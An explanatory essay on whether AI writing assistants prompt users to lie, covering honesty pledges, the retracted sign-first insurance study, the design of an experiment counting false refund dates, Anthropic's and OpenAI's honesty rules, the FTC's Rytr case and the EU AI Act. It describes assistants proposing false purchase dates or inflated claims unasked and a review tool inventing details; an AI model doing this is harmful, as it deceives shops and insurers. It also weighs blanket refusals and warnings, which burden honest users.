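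A pledge takes only a few seconds, but people who make the same one every month may stop reading it, and this experiment tested only one pledge per person. Young (2025) points out in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* that people who file a British tax return already have to tick a box confirming that it is honest. Pledges can also annoy people. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found a small average benefit of 0.13 standard deviations, but in one of its studies the oath increased dishonesty, which the researchers describe as reactance, or resistance to pressure.

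An earlier and more famous finding about pledges turned out to be wrong. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments with 161 people and the mileage that 13,488 customers reported to a car insurer. Governments around the world worked to put the idea into practice.

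All five original researchers later worked with Kristal, Whillans and colleagues on *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (2020). In six new studies with 5,794 people, the team found no benefit from signing first. One study directly repeated the first laboratory experiment, with 1,235 people instead of 101.

The team also noticed that, in the insurance data, customers who would sign at the bottom had driven an average of 75,035 miles before the experiment, compared with 59,693 for those who would sign at the top. Random assignment would almost never produce so large a difference between groups of that size. Data Colada then published evidence, most of it uncovered by anonymous researchers, that someone had fabricated the data. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021, according to a note by co-author Nina Mazar on the website Many Co-Authors.

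We can't infer from the retraction whether a pledge is better than no pledge, because the 2012 paper mainly compared two positions for the same signature. Mazar and Dan Ariely, who both co-wrote that paper, were also among the dozens of collaborators on the 2025 study, but according to the preprint, only Zickfeld collected and analysed the data.

### Counting the lies a feature causes

A developer can find out whether a feature creates new intentions to deceive by withholding it from a random group of users and counting false statements in both groups. The developer must know the truth to count them. For refund requests, the shop's sales records show when each customer bought the item, although customers who realise this will probably lie less than usual. A paid exercise like the tax game avoids that problem but is less realistic. Kristal and colleagues detected lies with word puzzles, some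 of which had no solution, so anyone who claimed to have solved more than the solvable number must have been lying.

Both groups should have to type the date into the same box, so that lying is equally easy for both and fewer false dates come from users who approved a draft without reading it. The developer should count every false date, whether or not the user took it from a suggestion. That way, someone who copies a false date from the assistant but would have typed one anyway doesn't add to the difference between the groups.

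Suppose 2% of users give a false date without the suggestion and 3% do with it. The number of users needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.03. Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the feature has no effect, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The first term comes to 7.84, the bracket to 0.0487 and the divisor to 0.0001, so each group needs about 3,800 users. The developer would expect about 76 false dates in one group and 114 in the other.

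That is a small experiment for a company with millions of users, but its estimate would be imprecise. If it found a difference of one percentage point, the margin of error would put the true figure between about 0.3 and 1.7 points. Among a million users, the suggestion could be causing anywhere from about 3,000 to 17,000 additional false statements.

The experiment would need to be much larger if few users noticed the suggestion. If only one in five saw it, the overall rate would rise from 2% to 2.2%, and each group would need about 81,000 users. The developer can't solve this by comparing users who opened the suggestion with everyone else, because people looking for a way to get more money may be more likely to open it. The developer should also check that the two groups were alike before the experiment. That check would have exposed the problem with the insurance mileages.

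A company could test the remedies the same way. It could give half its users the ordinary assistant and half a version that asks for the facts first, then compare how many false statements each group makes. It could also turn off suggestions for everyone afterwards and keep counting, to see whether the suggestions had changed people's readiness to deceive.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

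Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be more honest than most people. It should not tell even white lies, and it should almost never deceive anyone it deals with. These rules cover only Claude's own statements. Whether Claude should help users deceive somebody else depends on a judgement about harm, including how likely and serious it is and whether Claude would cause it directly. Askell and Carlsmith do not want Claude to produce deceptive documents or help people who seek to deceive, but they allow exceptions such as deceptive scenarios for testing AI safety.

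For the refund on the 34-day-old television, the rule that applies depends on who deceives whom. Claude breaks the honesty rules if it tells the user that the purchase falls within the 30-day refund period, or if it deals with the shop itself and gives a false date. If the user knowingly asks for a letter with a false date, the false statement is the user's, and Claude has to weigh the harm.

Claude could also propose the false date unasked. Askell and Carlsmith generally hold what Claude does uninstructed to a higher standard than what it does on request. They compare this to a financial adviser, who is more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments unasked than for doing so on the client's orders. This distinction fits the one between enabling a lie and giving someone the intention to tell it.

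Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, its models should refuse when a user reveals an illicit purpose, and should not encourage illicit behaviour. If the purpose is unclear, the model should usually assume good intentions and help. It should never ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. It could still ask when someone bought a television, because it needs the date to write the request.

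OpenAI prohibits agents from high-risk activities, including deception and hacking, unless their instructions explicitly authorise them. An agent should therefore not decide by itself to give a shop a false date. A user's permission would not make fraud acceptable, because the ban on helping with illicit behaviour is among the highest-level rules. Under OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, models should give priority to higher-level instructions when instructions conflict. A white lie to a colleague breaks no law, so a user may have more freedom to authorise one.

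OpenAI leaves much of the problem of scams to its usage policies and to measures outside the model, because the harm depends on what people do with a text. These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. Both companies acknowledge that the models do not always behave that way, so only tests can show how often an assistant proposes a lie.

### Rytr and the European ban on manipulation

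In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing assistant, of giving its subscribers the means to deceive shoppers. According to the complaint, the assistant's feature for writing customer reviews added specific details that had nothing to do with what the subscriber had typed. A rule against adding facts the user didn't supply would prevent this. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* describes allegations that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC banned it from selling any review-writing service for 20 years, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

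A year later the FTC cancelled the ban by two votes to none. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three situations in which a company can break the law by supplying the means to deceive: it provides deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to deceive. The commissioners found that the complaint against Rytr fitted none of these. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review, and an honest customer could use the feature to write a first draft.

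Politics also played a part. Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the original order, had since become FTC chairman. He had argued that the case against Rytr would apply equally to makers of "pencils, paper, printers" and anything else people might use in a false advertisement. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump had also told the FTC to review orders that unduly burdened AI innovation.

The comparison with pencils fits people who had already decided to write fake reviews better than it fits a feature that invents details, because a pencil doesn't suggest what to write. But the commissioners were right that the complaint did not show that the feature had led to any published deception, let alone given anyone the idea to deceive.

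Their third situation could also discourage companies from looking for such evidence. A developer that ran the experiment described above and found that a suggestion led to more false claims would find it harder to say it had no reason to know. Regulators could reduce this problem by being more lenient with developers that run such tests and act on the results.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering new intentions. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or somebody else. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover,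 whichever is higher.

The requirement that the person would otherwise have decided differently is close to the test for a new intention. A false message on a claim form, such as "most people list a higher value", could meet this requirement and count as a deceptive technique. It is much less clear whether one claim padded by £300 does significant harm to an insurer, or how a court would treat thousands of such claims together. An openly displayed suggestion to change £600 to £900 may not be covered, because it hides nothing and does not clearly prevent the user from making an informed decision.

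### Harmless lies, honest users and other tools

Many deceptions harm nobody, and some protect people. Someone planning a surprise party has to mislead the guest of honour, and a woman may want a violent former partner to believe she has moved to another city. An assistant that refused to help with any deception would fail both of them.

Developers can avoid most of this problem by setting different rules for what an assistant proposes and what it does on request. People who need a protective lie usually know it and can ask for help. If they don't ask, the assistant can suggest something honest, such as not replying. The drawback is that a frightened person might not think of a lie that would have kept her safe.

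Pledges may also do less to discourage harmless lies than selfish ones. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, a truth-telling oath lowered the overall share of dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, although this drop was not quite statistically significant. Lies that benefited the sender at the receiver's expense fell by more than half, but the oath had much less effect on lies that benefited both.

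Warnings mostly reach people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users would lie and a warning about fraud stops five of them. The 980 honest users have to read it too, which is 196 for every lie prevented. Askell and Carlsmith similarly object to assuming bad intentions, because this insults people with legitimate reasons for a request. Designers can ask everyone for a purchase date without accusing anyone, or remove a suggestion that prompts lies, which doesn't require a warning.

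Users whose assistant refuses to help them lie may go to another tool or write the lie themselves. This is a serious objection to relying on refusals, especially for a lie as simple as a false date. Research on crime suggests that some users would give up, as most people who used foil-wrapped coins on the London Underground seem to have done. But another chatbot is much easier to find than the metalworking equipment those people would have needed to keep cheating.

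The objection is weaker against removing suggestions that users didn't ask for. A user who would never have thought of changing the date has no reason to look for a tool that will change it. If the suggestion raises the share of users who make false statements from 2% to 3%, removing it should prevent the additional 1% even if all of the original 2% switch to another tool.

But honest users might also leave if another assistant writes more flattering drafts. If only one developer stopped offering such drafts, it could lose customers without reducing the total number of exaggerated claims. Insurers and shops could prevent this by requiring every assistant that submits a claim to show where each date and price came from.
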